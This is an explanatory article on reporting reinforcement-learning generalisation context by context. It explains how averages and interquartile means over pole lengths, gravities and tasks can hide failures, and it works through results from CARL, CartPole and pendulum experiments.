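# Reporting Generalisation Context by Context in Reinforcement Learning

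## Contexts, test sets and the scores that get averaged

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In CartPole, a standard task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, and earns a point for every time step the pole stays upright. Researchers often test whether an agent copes with change by running it on many versions of a task, such as CartPole with poles of different lengths, and publish the average score. Suppose an agent is tested on ten poles and keeps eight up for the full 100 steps but drops the other two after 10 steps. Its average is 82. An agent that keeps every pole up for exactly 82 steps has the same average, but the difference between the two agents matters to anyone who needs to balance one particular pole.

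Per-context reporting means publishing a score for each version of the task, alongside or instead of the average. In practice, an agent can succeed on some versions and fail on others. In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) found that a single CartPole agent trained on many pole lengths finished around 40% fewer episodes than agents that each trained on one length.

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action from what it observes. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting position until success, failure or a time limit. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

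### One task, many contexts

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. This describes one environment with one set of physical laws. A contextual Markov decision process, which Hallak and colleagues formalised in 2015, adds a context c, which is a setting or list of settings, such as gravity or pole length. The states and actions are the same in every context, but the transition rule, written Pᶜ(s′ | s, a), depends on c, and sometimes the reward does too. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which the context may change between episodes but never within one. A context instance is one particular value of c, or one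 combination of values if c is a list.

The pendulum task shows how a context gets into the dynamics. The agent applies a torque u to a rod and tries to swing it upright. In each time step of length Δt, the rod's angular velocity changes by

Δt · ( (3g / 2l) · sin θ + 3u / (m l²) )

where θ is the angle from upright and gravity g, length l and mass m make up the context. Double the length and the gravity term halves, while the same torque has only a quarter of its former effect. A policy that learned on the short rod will push too feebly on the long one, though nothing in the angle or the velocity at that moment reveals the difference.

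Contexts can also change the reward without changing the dynamics. If an agent walks across an empty grid towards a goal, moving the goal from its right to its left reverses which steps lead to reward, but each step still moves the agent the same way. Most of the work on per-context scores concerns dynamics. Benjamins and colleagues' benchmark library, CARL, has 145 context settings, of which 99% affect the dynamics and 4% affect the reward.

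### Training, eval-in and eval-out

In zero-shot testing, researchers train a policy on some contexts, stop all learning, and run it in contexts it has not met. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, use three sets of contexts for this. One of their tasks is BallInCup, in which the agent swings a ball on a tendon and tries to catch it in a cup. Its context has two dimensions:

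| Set | Gravity | Tendon length |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 8 to 12 | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| Eval-in | 8 to 12 | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| Eval-out | 1 to 8, or 12 to 20 | 0.1 to 0.24, or 0.36 to 0.5 |

Each set contains 20 context instances, and no instance belongs to two sets. The eval-in set tests interpolation with new instances inside the training range, and the eval-out set tests extrapolation with instances outside it.

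That split covers every context when there is one dimension, but with two it leaves some out. A gravity of 10 with a tendon of 0.45 is inside the training range on one axis and outside it on the other, so no set contains it if both values of an eval-out instance come from the ranges in the table. If the whole range, gravity from 1 to 20 and tendon from 0.1 to 0.5, is drawn as a rectangle, about 6% of its area is training range, 55% is outside on both axes, and the remaining 38% or so is outside on exactly one.

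Authors disagree on what to call that 38%. Kirk and colleagues count it as extrapolation along a single factor, which they expect to be easier than extrapolation along both. Benjamins and colleagues count a test context as extrapolation only if every factor lies outside the training range, so they would class the same instances as interpolation. The meaning of "eval-out" also varies between tasks within a single paper. In the version of CartPole that Benad and colleagues use, the two context variables are pole length and a switch that reverses the motor. The agent trains on both positions of the switch, so an eval-out instance is new only in pole length. Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) use only continuous contexts in *Dreaming of Many Worlds* because generalising to an unseen value of a discrete setting has no clear meaning.

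The combinations of context values in the training set matter, as well as the range of each value. Kirk and colleagues give the example of an agent that trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. It has trained on a friction of 0.5 and a gravity of 0.5, but never together. They call a test on that pair combinatorial interpolation. An agent could pass every test that varies only friction or only gravity and still fail this one.

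### The table behind the number

Every test episode produces one return, which has four labels: the task, the context instance, the run (one complete training of the agent from its own random seed) and the rollout (one test episode of the trained agent). A published score summarises the resulting four-way table.

Benad and colleagues test each agent on 14 tasks, with 20 context instances per set, 10 runs and 10 rollouts, so each agent's headline score on a single context set summarises 28,000 returns. They first average the 10 rollouts in each context, then average over the 20 contexts. This leaves 140 scores, one per task and run, none of which belongs to a single context. The headline score is the interquartile mean of these 140 scores, which is the mean of the middle half.

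As long as every cell has the same number of entries and the only operation is the plain mean, the order of averaging makes no difference. It starts to matter once any step uses something else, such as a median. Here is an invented example with four pole lengths and four runs, already averaged over rollouts:

| Pole length | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean over runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
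| Short | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Medium | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Long | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Very long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over lengths | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | |

Two legitimate ways of summarising the same sixteen entries give different scores. Averaging over pole lengths and then taking the median over runs gives 75, while averaging over runs and then taking the median over pole lengths gives 100.

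If each run instead scores 0 on a different pole length, averaging over lengths first still gives four 75s, so these averages cannot distinguish the new table from the original. Averaging over runs first does distinguish them, because it now gives 75 for every length, where the original table gave three 100s and a 0. The two problems need different fixes, since the training method fails on very long poles in the original table, while in the new one it can learn every length but is unreliable.

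Scores from different tasks also need a common scale before they can be combined. A return of 900 is close to the ceiling in BallInCup but poor in a hopping task where returns run into the thousands. The usual solution is to normalise each score as (return − low) / (high − low), with two reference points for each task. Benad and colleagues use 0 and 1000 for BallInCup and 0 and 3800 for the hopper, and apply the same pair to every context within a task. This makes tasks comparable, but not necessarily contexts. Benjamins and colleagues point out that changing a context can lower the best achievable return and, in extreme cases, make the task unsolvable. If the best possible return in BallInCup under very strong gravity were 600, a flawless agent would score only 0.6.

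Distinguishing a hard context from a weak agent requires an estimate of the best return in each context. Benjamins and colleagues define the optimality gap as the best return minus the agent's return, averaged over contexts. Since the best return is seldom known, they use the return of a specialist, an agent trained on only one context. This estimate is imperfect because a specialist can also fall short of the best return, and it requires a lot of training, since 64 contexts need 64 specialists. Although the optimality gap is an average, the differences for individual contexts can also be reported.

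### What the agent is told

Whether a failure is avoidable depends partly on what information the agent has. A context-blind agent, also called "hidden", "context-oblivious" or "context-unaware", receives only the ordinary observation. A concatenation agent also receives the context values, appended to its observation, so in CartPole it would get the pole length along with the cart's position and speed. Domain randomisation means training a context-blind agent across many contexts in the hope that it will cope with all of them. Prasanna and colleagues note that people who use it mostly try to make the training range wide enough to cover the conditions they expect later, which an eval-out test deliberately does not allow.

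A small example from Benjamins and colleagues shows why coping with all of them may be impossible. An agent in a starting state chooses between two actions, a₀ and a₁. In context 1, a₀ leads to a state worth 10. In context 2 the dynamics differ and a₀ leads to a state worth 1. In context 3 a₀ leads to the same state as in context 1, but that state is now worth only 1. To complete the arithmetic, suppose that a₁ always earns whichever of the two rewards a₀ misses:

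| Policy | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a₀ | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Always a₁ | 1 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Toss a fair coin | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Told the context | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The starting state looks the same in all three contexts, so a context-blind policy must treat them alike. If training maximises the mean, the best such policy is "always a₁", which is perfect in two contexts and incurs all its loss in the third. The coin toss avoids the bad case but has a lower mean. Maximising an average can therefore concentrate failure in the minority contexts. The average is also the standard objective, and Kirk and colleagues define the goal of zero-shot transfer as the expected return over the test contexts.

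Benjamins and colleagues generalise the example by comparing two contexts state by state. If only one context can reach a state, the policy can take the best action for that context, and if both can reach it and share a best action, the policy can take that one. A conflict state is one that both contexts can reach but where no action is best for both. A single context-blind policy can be optimal in both contexts if and only if there are no conflict states. This gives their theorem that an optimal policy for every context is guaranteed to exist only if the policy may depend on the context as well as the state.

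The theorem concerns only exact optimality, so the unavoidable loss might be tiny. It is about which policies exist, so a concatenation agent may still fail to learn the right one. It also assumes that the observation does not reveal the context. An agent that works from camera images can see how long the pole is, and an agent with memory can push once and infer its length from what happens.

How much a context-blind agent must lose therefore depends on the task. Benad and colleagues call a family of contexts non-overlapping if every context-blind policy without memory falls short of the optimum by at least some fixed amount in at least one context. Their main case is the reversed motor. Running a policy with the motor reversed is like running its mirror image with the motor working normally, and in many tasks a policy and its mirror image cannot both succeed. If their two returns sum to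 at most 100, the policy's average over the two motor settings is at most 50. It can reach 50 by scoring 100 and 0, or by scoring 50 twice. Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues had similarly concluded in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) that, for some classes of problem, a context-blind policy cannot do well over the whole range of contexts.

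On the tasks that Benad and colleagues label overlapping, which mostly vary gravity, friction or motor strength, domain randomisation and the concatenation agent both have an average normalised score of 0.71. On the non-overlapping tasks, domain randomisation drops to 0.41, while the concatenation agent reaches 0.74. Some of that contrast results from the labelling, since the authors assigned the labels partly by looking at how well context-blind agents did. Two agents with the same average, as on the overlapping tasks, can also still fail in different contexts.

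## The interquartile mean: what it was made for and which failures it drops

Papers that test a policy in many contexts often summarise the results with an interquartile mean (IQM). The IQM became popular in reinforcement learning through *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), and textbooks such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) now teach it. Agarwal and colleagues make a strong case for using it when training runs are scarce, but contexts were not their concern.

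### Medians from a handful of runs

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five training runs on each of 50-odd Atari video games take more than 1,000 days on a graphics processor. Because training takes so long, most papers use only three to ten runs per task. Many then report a single mean or median without showing how much it would change if the experiment were repeated.

Agarwal and colleagues measured that movement on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent gets 100,000 steps of play per game, or two to three hours. Most published results on it came from three or five runs. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on every game and scored each run by its average return over 100 test episodes, normalised so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Then they repeatedly drew small samples from the 100 runs and computed the median over games for each sample,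 as a paper with so few runs would have reported it.

The medians varied so much that published comparisons could rank algorithms in the wrong order. The algorithm DER had looked worse than OTR, but the larger sample suggests that it may be better. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a reliable median takes 50 to 100 runs per game. They also compared the algorithm SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using the median, it took 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% one. With no improvement, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%.

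Medians from few runs are also biased, meaning they are wrong on average, not just noisy. Suppose an agent always scores 0 on one game and 1 on a second. On a third, it scores 5 in a tenth of runs and 0 in the rest, so its true mean there is 0.5, which is also the true median over the three games. With a single run, however, the median is 0 nine times out of ten and 1 otherwise, which averages 0.1. In the Atari data, SPR's expected median with 5 runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over a version of the rival algorithm DrQ.

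The plain mean is less erratic in this respect, but one extreme task can dominate it. *R2R2* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an algorithm updates its networks 20 times per step of experience instead of once. It normalises each return so that the same algorithm's average with one update per step is 1. For one baseline, the return on a task where a simulated humanoid has to run rose from about 1 to 58, out of a possible 1,000. That is still poor, but the normalised score is 50. The mean over all eleven tasks is therefore 5.28, as if the extra updates had made the algorithm five times better, while the mean over the other ten is only 0.78. The IQM is 0.87, which is a much fairer summary.

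The IQM avoids both problems by discarding the lowest and highest quarters of all the scores and averaging the rest. A median of task scores depends on the size of at most two of them. In the Atari study, detecting a given improvement took far fewer runs with the IQM than with the median. The IQM was also much less biased. Going from 3 runs to 100 changed SPR's expected IQM by 0.006 and its expected median by 0.05.

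### Intervals, and the case against detailed tables

Agarwal and colleagues also want every aggregate score to come with an interval, which they compute with the stratified bootstrap. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) sets out the steps for an Atari experiment with three runs per game. The procedure randomly draws three runs from each game's three with replacement, so a run may appear more than once or not at all, and then computes the IQM of all the drawn scores. It repeats this 50,000 times, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting IQMs form a 95% interval. The bootstrap is called "stratified" because it draws within each game separately, which keeps the number of runs per game constant.

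Three runs is on the low side for this method. When Agarwal and colleagues checked it against 200 runs of one algorithm, the intervals were good from about ten runs but too narrow with three. The intervals also cover only new runs on the same games. When they resampled the games as well, to estimate performance on a different selection, the intervals became much wider. Similarly, a score from a test on 20 sampled contexts could change with another 20 from the same range.

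In a context study, one trained agent usually produces the scores in all 20 contexts, so it is safer to resample whole runs, keeping each run's scores together. An unlucky run may score poorly in most contexts, and resampling each context independently would mix lucky and unlucky runs and tend to make the interval too narrow. Atari games can be resampled independently because each game has its own training runs.

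Agarwal and colleagues considered tables that list a score for every task, but rejected them as the main format. They argue that such tables are overwhelming beyond a few tasks and often omit standard deviations. Even with standard deviations, a table describes the scores incompletely if their distribution has several peaks or a long tail, as it does on many Atari games.

Their data also support a statistical objection. It seems to me harder to answer than the objection about readability, because a good plot can make many numbers easier to read without reducing their uncertainty.

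Bootstrap intervals for the mean score on a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs to be reliable, and for many games even 30 were too few, while aggregate scores needed only five to ten. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly advises that five runs in a single environment are almost never enough for strong claims, and that 30 can be too few if the scores are heavily skewed. A plot with one cell per context has the same problem, because ten training runs give each cell only ten independent scores.

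### How to compute it

The interquartile mean pools the normalised scores from every run on every task, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With 26 games and 10 runs of each, there are 260 scores, so 65 are dropped from each end and 130 remain. If the number of scores does not divide by four, the usual rule rounds down the number dropped from each end. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for instance, has nine runs per environment, so it drops the best two and worst two and averages the middle five.

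In that last case, the interquartile mean discards unlucky and lucky runs of the same experiment. When a researcher also pools tasks or contexts, it can instead discard whole tasks or contexts that were hard for every run.

In an invented example with 20 contexts, policy A scores 1 in fifteen contexts and 0 in the other five, while policy B scores 0.8 in all twenty. The IQM drops the five lowest and five highest scores, which removes all of A's failures and gives A an IQM of 1.0, against 0.8 for B. However, B has the higher mean (0.8 to 0.75) and the higher minimum (0.8 to 0).

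The result depends on how many contexts A fails in:

| Contexts where A scores 0 | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Up to five failures do not change A's IQM, because they fit into the lowest quarter of the scores, which the IQM discards. From the sixth onwards, each failure lowers the IQM by 0.1, twice as much as it lowers the mean, and with eight failures A falls behind B. The median stays unchanged until nearly half the scores are failures, which is one of the reasons Agarwal and colleagues give for replacing it. The IQM also discards the highest quarter of the scores, so with fifteen failures A's IQM is 0, although A is perfect in five contexts.

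When scores tie, the interquartile mean can depend on how the middle half is defined. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) keeps every score whose value is between the first and third quartiles, inclusive, instead of dropping a fixed number of scores from each end. With eight failures, A's first quartile is 0 and its third is 1, so this rule keeps all twenty scores and gives 0.6 instead of 0.7. Scores in control tasks often bunch at success and failure, so a paper should state which rule it uses.

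Whether it is reasonable to rank A first depends on what the five contexts represent, which the IQM does not take into account. If they are physically impossible, A's zeros are not evidence about the policy, and dropping them is sensible. If they are robots that a customer will own, B is the better choice.

### Trimming and blurring

In the example, each context's score entered the IQM separately, and the calculation trimmed the failures. Many researchers average over contexts first, which loses failures in a different way.

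Suppose A and B each have ten runs that all behave as described. Averaging over contexts gives A ten scores of 0.75 and B ten scores of 0.8. The IQM is 0.75 for A and 0.8 for B, so the ranking reverses. The failures now count in full, but the IQM doesn't distinguish A from a policy that scores 0.75 in every context.

Averaging over contexts first leaves one score per task and run, which avoids the problem of contexts that share a trained agent. It also stops a task with many versions from outweighing the others. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), a study of modified Atari games, averages over each game's variants before taking the IQM over games and runs.

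With several tasks, though, the IQM can still trim failures after scores are averaged over contexts. Benad and colleagues, who average over contexts first, have 14 tasks and 10 runs, so their IQM drops the lowest 35 of 140 scores. If a policy scored 0 in every run of three tasks and 0.8 everywhere else, all 30 zeros would be dropped and the IQM would be 0.8, the same as if it had no failures. The plain mean would be 0.63. If the policy also scored 0 in every run of a fourth task, five of the 40 zeros would remain after trimming, and the IQM would drop only to 0.74.

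A partial failure can be averaged into its task's score and then trimmed along with that task. If a policy scores 0 in a quarter of the contexts of three tasks and 0.8 in all other contexts, averaging gives those three tasks scores of 0.6. Trimming then removes them, so the IQM is still 0.8. If the policy fails in a quarter of the contexts of every task, the IQM is 0.6. How much a failure lowers the IQM therefore depends on how many tasks share it.

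Whole tasks do drop out of published scores. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lim, Sha and colleagues, 2025) examines which runs the IQM discards on Atari 100k. Five runs on each of 26 games give 130 scores, so the lowest quarter holds the runs of about six games. It included almost all the runs of PrivateEye, Seaquest and Freeway, and the highest quarter included almost all those of Boxing, CrazyClimber and Krull. Lim and colleagues object that this encourages researchers to give up on the games at the bottom, since progress on a game there does not raise the score until the game leaves the lowest quarter.

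Something similar seems to have happened in Song and colleagues' experiments. With 20 updates per step, their method raised the mean score of the TD7 algorithm from 1.02 to 1.24, but its IQM only from 0.97 to 1.13. They explain that the method prevents catastrophic runs, which the IQM "effectively masks" by discarding the bottom 25%. Judging by the scores for each task, many of the discarded runs were probably not isolated accidents. Without the new method, TD7 averaged 0.40 on making a simulated dog walk and 0.55 on making it trot, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.11 over five runs each. All or nearly all of those ten runs were probably among the 13 lowest, which the IQM drops. A reader who saw only the IQM would miss two tasks on which the algorithm had lost about half its performance.

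### What the companion measures recover

Agarwal and colleagues never proposed the IQM as the only thing to report. They write that no single metric is enough to evaluate progress, and their software library, rliable, computes several others. For policies A and B, with one score per context, the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQM | 1.0 | 0.8 | A |
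| Mean | 0.75 | 0.8 | B |
| Optimality gap, target 1 (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.2 | B |
| Optimality gap, target 0.8 (lower is better) | 0.2 | 0 | B |
| Probability of improvement over the other policy | 0.75 | 0.25 | A |
| Mean of the lowest quarter | 0 | 0.8 | B |

A performance profile is a curve rather than a number. For each threshold τ, it gives the fraction of scores above τ:

F(τ) = (number of scores greater than τ) / (number of scores)

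A's profile is flat at 0.75 from τ = 0 until just below τ = 1. B's is flat at 1 until just below τ = 0.8, where it falls to 0. The profiles show that a quarter of A's scores are zero and that B never scores less than 0.8. If no score is negative, the mean is the area under the curve, while the IQM is twice the area in the horizontal band between heights 0.25 and 0.75. The IQM therefore leaves out the strip above that band, which is determined by the lowest quarter of the scores and is where A and B differ most.

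Profiles are harder to read when scores cover a wide range. Lim and colleagues complain that on Atari, where normalised scores go above 8, the usual plot draws attention to the high scores and hides differences among the low ones. This problem largely disappears when scores lie between 0 and 1.

The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target γ, counting any score above the target as no shortfall:

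gap = mean of max(γ − x, 0)

Benjamins and colleagues use the same name for the distance between an agent's return and the best return in each context. Agarwal and colleagues instead apply one fixed target to every score. If the target is 1 and no score exceeds it, the gap is 1 minus the mean, so it gives no information beyond the mean. A lower target is more informative here. At 0.8, B's gap is zero, so B meets the target in every context. A's gap is 0.2, which could come from five total failures or from twenty contexts that each fall short by 0.2.

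The probability of improvement is the chance that one algorithm beats another on a randomly chosen task. For each task, it compares every run of one with every run of the other, counting ties as half, and then averages over tasks. With contexts in place of tasks, A beats B in fifteen out of twenty, so the probability is 0.75. The measure ignores the size of each win, and A gains only 0.2 in each context it wins but loses 0.8 in each of the other five. It also depends heavily on the order of averaging. If the researcher averages over contexts first, every run of A scores 0.75 and every run of B scores 0.8, so the probability that A beats B drops to 0.

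In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the mean of the lowest 25% of runs, for readers who care about progress on the hardest tasks. The IQM discards these runs. When there is one score per context, their mean equals the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 25%. This mean separates A from B more sharply than any other number in the table.

All these measures reflect A's failures in some way, but none shows which contexts they occurred in. The table and the profile would be the same whether A's five zeros came from the five longest poles, the five shortest, or five scattered across the range. An engineer who wants to know which poles to avoid needs the context labels, which are dropped in the calculation. If the scores are averaged over contexts first, even the profile no longer shows the failures, because it is computed from ten scores of 0.75.

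Of the recommendations, only publishing the results of every run can preserve the labels. Agarwal and colleagues released theirs for each game, so anyone can look up where an algorithm failed. In a context study, the released file also needs a separate score for each context. A file with one score per task and run would follow the recommendation but not show in which contexts the algorithm failed.

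### When the ranking depends on the measure

The measures also give conflicting results for real algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues compared eight algorithms on 55 Atari games with a much longer training budget, and their order depended on whether the comparison used the median, the IQM or the optimality gap. Two algorithms, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, scored more than 50 times the human level on the game James Bond, which inflated their means. The change in order between the IQM and the optimality gap is more relevant to failures. Agarwal and colleagues infer from it that recent algorithms have improved on average relative to humans but seem to do worse on the games where they are below human level.

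The performance profiles show how such reversals arise. The algorithm IQN seems better than the algorithm Rainbow at thresholds of twice the human score and above, but worse at lower thresholds. Which one ranks higher therefore depends on whether the measure gives more weight to high scores or low ones. The authors note that with many tasks, one algorithm's curve rarely lies above another's throughout.

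A newer paper, *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026), tested ways for an agent to explore an environment by choosing goals that are both new and reachable. Its main method multiplies a novelty score by a reachability score, and a variant adds the two. The paper measured coverage (how much of the environment the agent visits) in 13 environments. The main method came first under every aggregate. The additive variant came second out of seven by IQM but fifth by median, because some of its runs collapsed in the two hardest mazes.

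The rankings reverse because the IQM pools individual runs and trims the collapsed ones, while the median uses each environment's average, which still includes them. In one of the two mazes, the additive variant's average coverage was 0.77, against 0.94 for the main method. The lower score put that maze in the lower half of the variant's 13 environments instead of the upper half, which reduced the median to about 0.83. If the variant had also scored 0.94 there, its median would have been 0.87 and it would have ranked second by that measure too. The median can therefore reflect failures that the IQM drops, even though it ignores a larger share of the scores after averaging.

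Yang and colleagues defend the IQM by saying that it reports typical performance without letting either extreme dominate. This is accurate, and the additive variant's typical run is good, but someone who can train only one agent for a hard maze has reason to care about the runs that collapse. Yang and colleagues also report the score for every environment. Their main method ranks first overall, but a competing method has the best score in four of the 26 combinations of environment and measure. In one of those four, a pendulum task, the competitor is an agent that acts at random.

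## CARL: Pendulum and CartPole results instance by instance

Benjamins and colleagues built their benchmark library, CARL (Context-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning), partly so that researchers can see in which contexts an agent fails. The library takes familiar tasks, including CartPole, a pendulum, simulated walking robots and levels of Super Mario, and lets researchers choose numerical values for settings such as gravity or friction. Many other tests of generalisation use randomly generated game levels, where the only setting may be a random seed. Pole lengths have a meaningful order that seeds lack, so researchers can tell how far apart two contexts are. Benjamins and colleagues want to use that order to find how far from the training contexts performance starts to fall, instead of relying only on the reward over all test contexts.

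In *CARL*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2021) illustrated the first version of the library by training an agent to land a spacecraft under gravities drawn from a normal distribution centred on Mars (mean 3.7 m/s², standard deviation 1.45) and testing it planet by planet. Mars and the Moon lie within the central 95% of that distribution, while Pluto, Earth, Neptune and Jupiter lie outside it. For the tests, they raised the crash penalty from 100 points to 10,000 so that crashes stood out from clumsy landings.

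Crashes were more frequent on planets with stronger gravity. Pluto, where gravity is weaker than in almost all the training contexts, had the fewest crashes of the unseen planets. However, fewer landings there scored as highly as those on Mars or the Moon, probably because the agent wasted fuel by braking more than Pluto's gravity requires. An average over the unseen planets would not distinguish wasted fuel on Pluto from crashes on planets with stronger gravity.

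### Changing one pendulum setting at a time

In the first experiment in *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins and colleagues used SAC, a common algorithm for continuous actions, to train a context-blind agent on only the standard pendulum task. They then varied one setting at a time from 0.1 to 2.2 times its default, in steps of 0.1, and ran ten test episodes at each value.

The CARL paper plots the results as empirical cumulative distribution functions, with a separate curve for each value of a setting. The height of a curve at a return x is the share of episodes with a return of x or less, so a curve further to the right means better results. Each curve is a performance profile flipped vertically, drawn for one context rather than for all contexts together.

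Such a curve contains more information than the mean return for each context. Returns in this task are negative, and a rod that hangs motionless for a whole episode earns about −1,970. Suppose that in one context 70 of 100 episodes return −200 and the other 30 return −1,500. The mean is −590, and the curve rises to 0.3 at −1,500, stays flat, and rises to 1 at −200. If every episode returned −590, the mean would be the same, but the curve would have a single step. The difference matters because each episode starts at a random angle, and an agent may succeed when the rod starts near the top but fail when it starts at the bottom.

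Changing the largest starting angle or the largest starting speed did no harm at any value. The default already allows the rod to start anywhere on the circle, so a smaller maximum angle only removes starting positions and a larger one adds none. The starting speed goes up to 2.2 radians per second, which the rod exceeds in an ordinary swing. Neither setting changes the pendulum's dynamics. However, the agent did poorly at several values of the speed limit, the time step, gravity and the rod's length.

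The speed limit has an abrupt threshold. The task was hard when the limit was below 0.7 times its default, and much easier above that. The pendulum's equation seems to account for this. The documentation of the standard task, the Farama Foundation's *Pendulum*, gives a default speed limit of 8 radians per second and a maximum torque of 2. That torque is too weak to lift the rod directly, so the agent must swing it back and forth to build up speed. With default gravity, length and mass, and full torque in the direction of motion, the rod's acceleration at an angle φ from the hanging position is

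φ″ = 6 − 15 sin φ

Up to about 24° this is positive, so the rod can still gain speed. Between 24° and 156° gravity outweighs the torque and the rod slows down. Beyond 156° the torque is stronger again and can push the rod the rest of the way. The rod must therefore pass 24° with enough speed ω to get through the middle stretch:

½ ω² = ∫ (15 sin φ − 6) dφ ≈ 13.6, integrated from 24° to 156°

This gives a speed of about 5.2 radians per second, or 0.65 times the default limit. The simulator enforces the limit strictly. PyTorch's code for the same task, for example, cuts any higher speed back to the limit after every step. So no policy can swing the rod up from the bottom at 0.6 times the default limit, though it is just possible at 0.7. At 0.6, only episodes that start near the top can succeed.

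Length has no such threshold. Benjamins and colleagues found that very short and very long rods were both hard, with a smoother transition in between. A torque's effect is proportional to 1/l², so it changes continuously with the length l. On the default rod, full torque changes the speed by 0.3 radians per second in one time step. On a rod a tenth as long, the same torque would change it by 30, far beyond the speed limit, so a policy that learned fine corrections on the default rod will overshoot. On a rod 2.2 times as long, the change is only 0.06. Gravity's effect on the speed also weakens, but by less, so the agent needs more swings to reach the top, and even a perfect agent would earn less reward.

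The curves do not show whether a failure comes from such physical limits or from poor generalisation. By the same calculation as before, gravity above about 1.65 times its default makes it impossible to swing the rod up from the bottom, because the rod would have to exceed the default speed limit. Very short time steps cause a similar problem. An episode in the standard task lasts 200 steps, which is ten seconds by default. If each step is a tenth as long, the episode lasts one second, which is too short to build up a swing. Benjamins and colleagues acknowledge such limits, but they conclude from this experiment that zero-shot generalisation cannot compensate for changes in dynamics. The results at moderate lengths support that conclusion better than those at low speed limits, where the agent could not have succeeded.

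### Thirty points and 40% of the episodes

The second experiment compares an agent trained in many contexts with specialists trained in one context each, which also helps to show which contexts are solvable. For CartPole, Benjamins and colleagues drew 64 pole lengths uniformly between 0.25 and 0.75, around the default of 0.5. They trained one context-blind agent, the generalist, on all 64 lengths in rotation, and a separate specialist on each length. They used C51, an algorithm for tasks with a few discrete actions, and tested each agent for ten episodes in every context it had trained on. The generalist faced no unseen lengths, so the experiment measures how much harder it is to learn 64 lengths together than one at a time.

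The generalist scored at least 30 points lower by the mean, the median and the IQM, which Benjamins and colleagues describe as "not a huge decrease". But it also finished around 40% fewer episodes. On the project's website, they report that it reached the solution threshold on 40% fewer instances.

Both descriptions can be accurate because CartPole awards one point per step up to a cap. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the cap is 200 or 500, depending on the version, and Benjamins and colleagues do not state which they used. If the cap is 200 and the pole falls at step 150, the agent keeps three quarters of the points, but the episode counts as unfinished, as it would if the pole fell at step 10. The solution threshold is also strict, at 195 out of 200 or 475 out of 500.

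Here is an invented example with 100 episodes per row and a cap of 200:

| | Finished (200) | Fell at 150 | Fell at 80 | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 75 | 25 | 0 | 187.5 | 200 | 200 |
| Generalist | 45 | 30 | 25 | 155 | 150 | 170 |

The generalist finishes 40% fewer episodes, but its mean is only 17% lower and its IQM 15% lower. A loss of 30 points is 6% of the 500-point cap. The mean is a fair summary if a fall at step 150 is nearly as good as no fall, but if any fall breaks the robot, the number of finished episodes is the relevant score, and the mean greatly understates how much worse the generalist is.

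Benjamins and colleagues define the optimality gap as the average difference between the specialists' scores and the generalist's. Unlike in Agarwal and colleagues' measure of the same name, a score above the target can offset a shortfall elsewhere. This doesn't matter when the target is the true optimum, which no agent can beat. But here the target is a specialist's score, and a specialist can fail to learn. If the generalist beats a failed specialist by 50 points on one pole, that cancels a real loss of 50 points on another.

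The gap also does not show that a context-blind policy cannot balance all 64 poles. The generalist trained on the lengths in rotation, so each length got only a sixty-fourth of its training. If all the agents had the same training budget, part of the gap may come from too little training on each length, and a longer run could reduce it. The pendulum results, with lengths between 1 and 2.2, showed a similar but smaller gap.

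The number of finished episodes also doesn't show which poles fell. Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) provide some of this detail in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*. They tested CartPole agents on 16 pole lengths, some inside the training range and others shorter or longer, with ten runs and 30 episodes per length. They chose pole length because short and long poles are both difficult and fail in different ways. With gravity or push strength, usually only one extreme is difficult.

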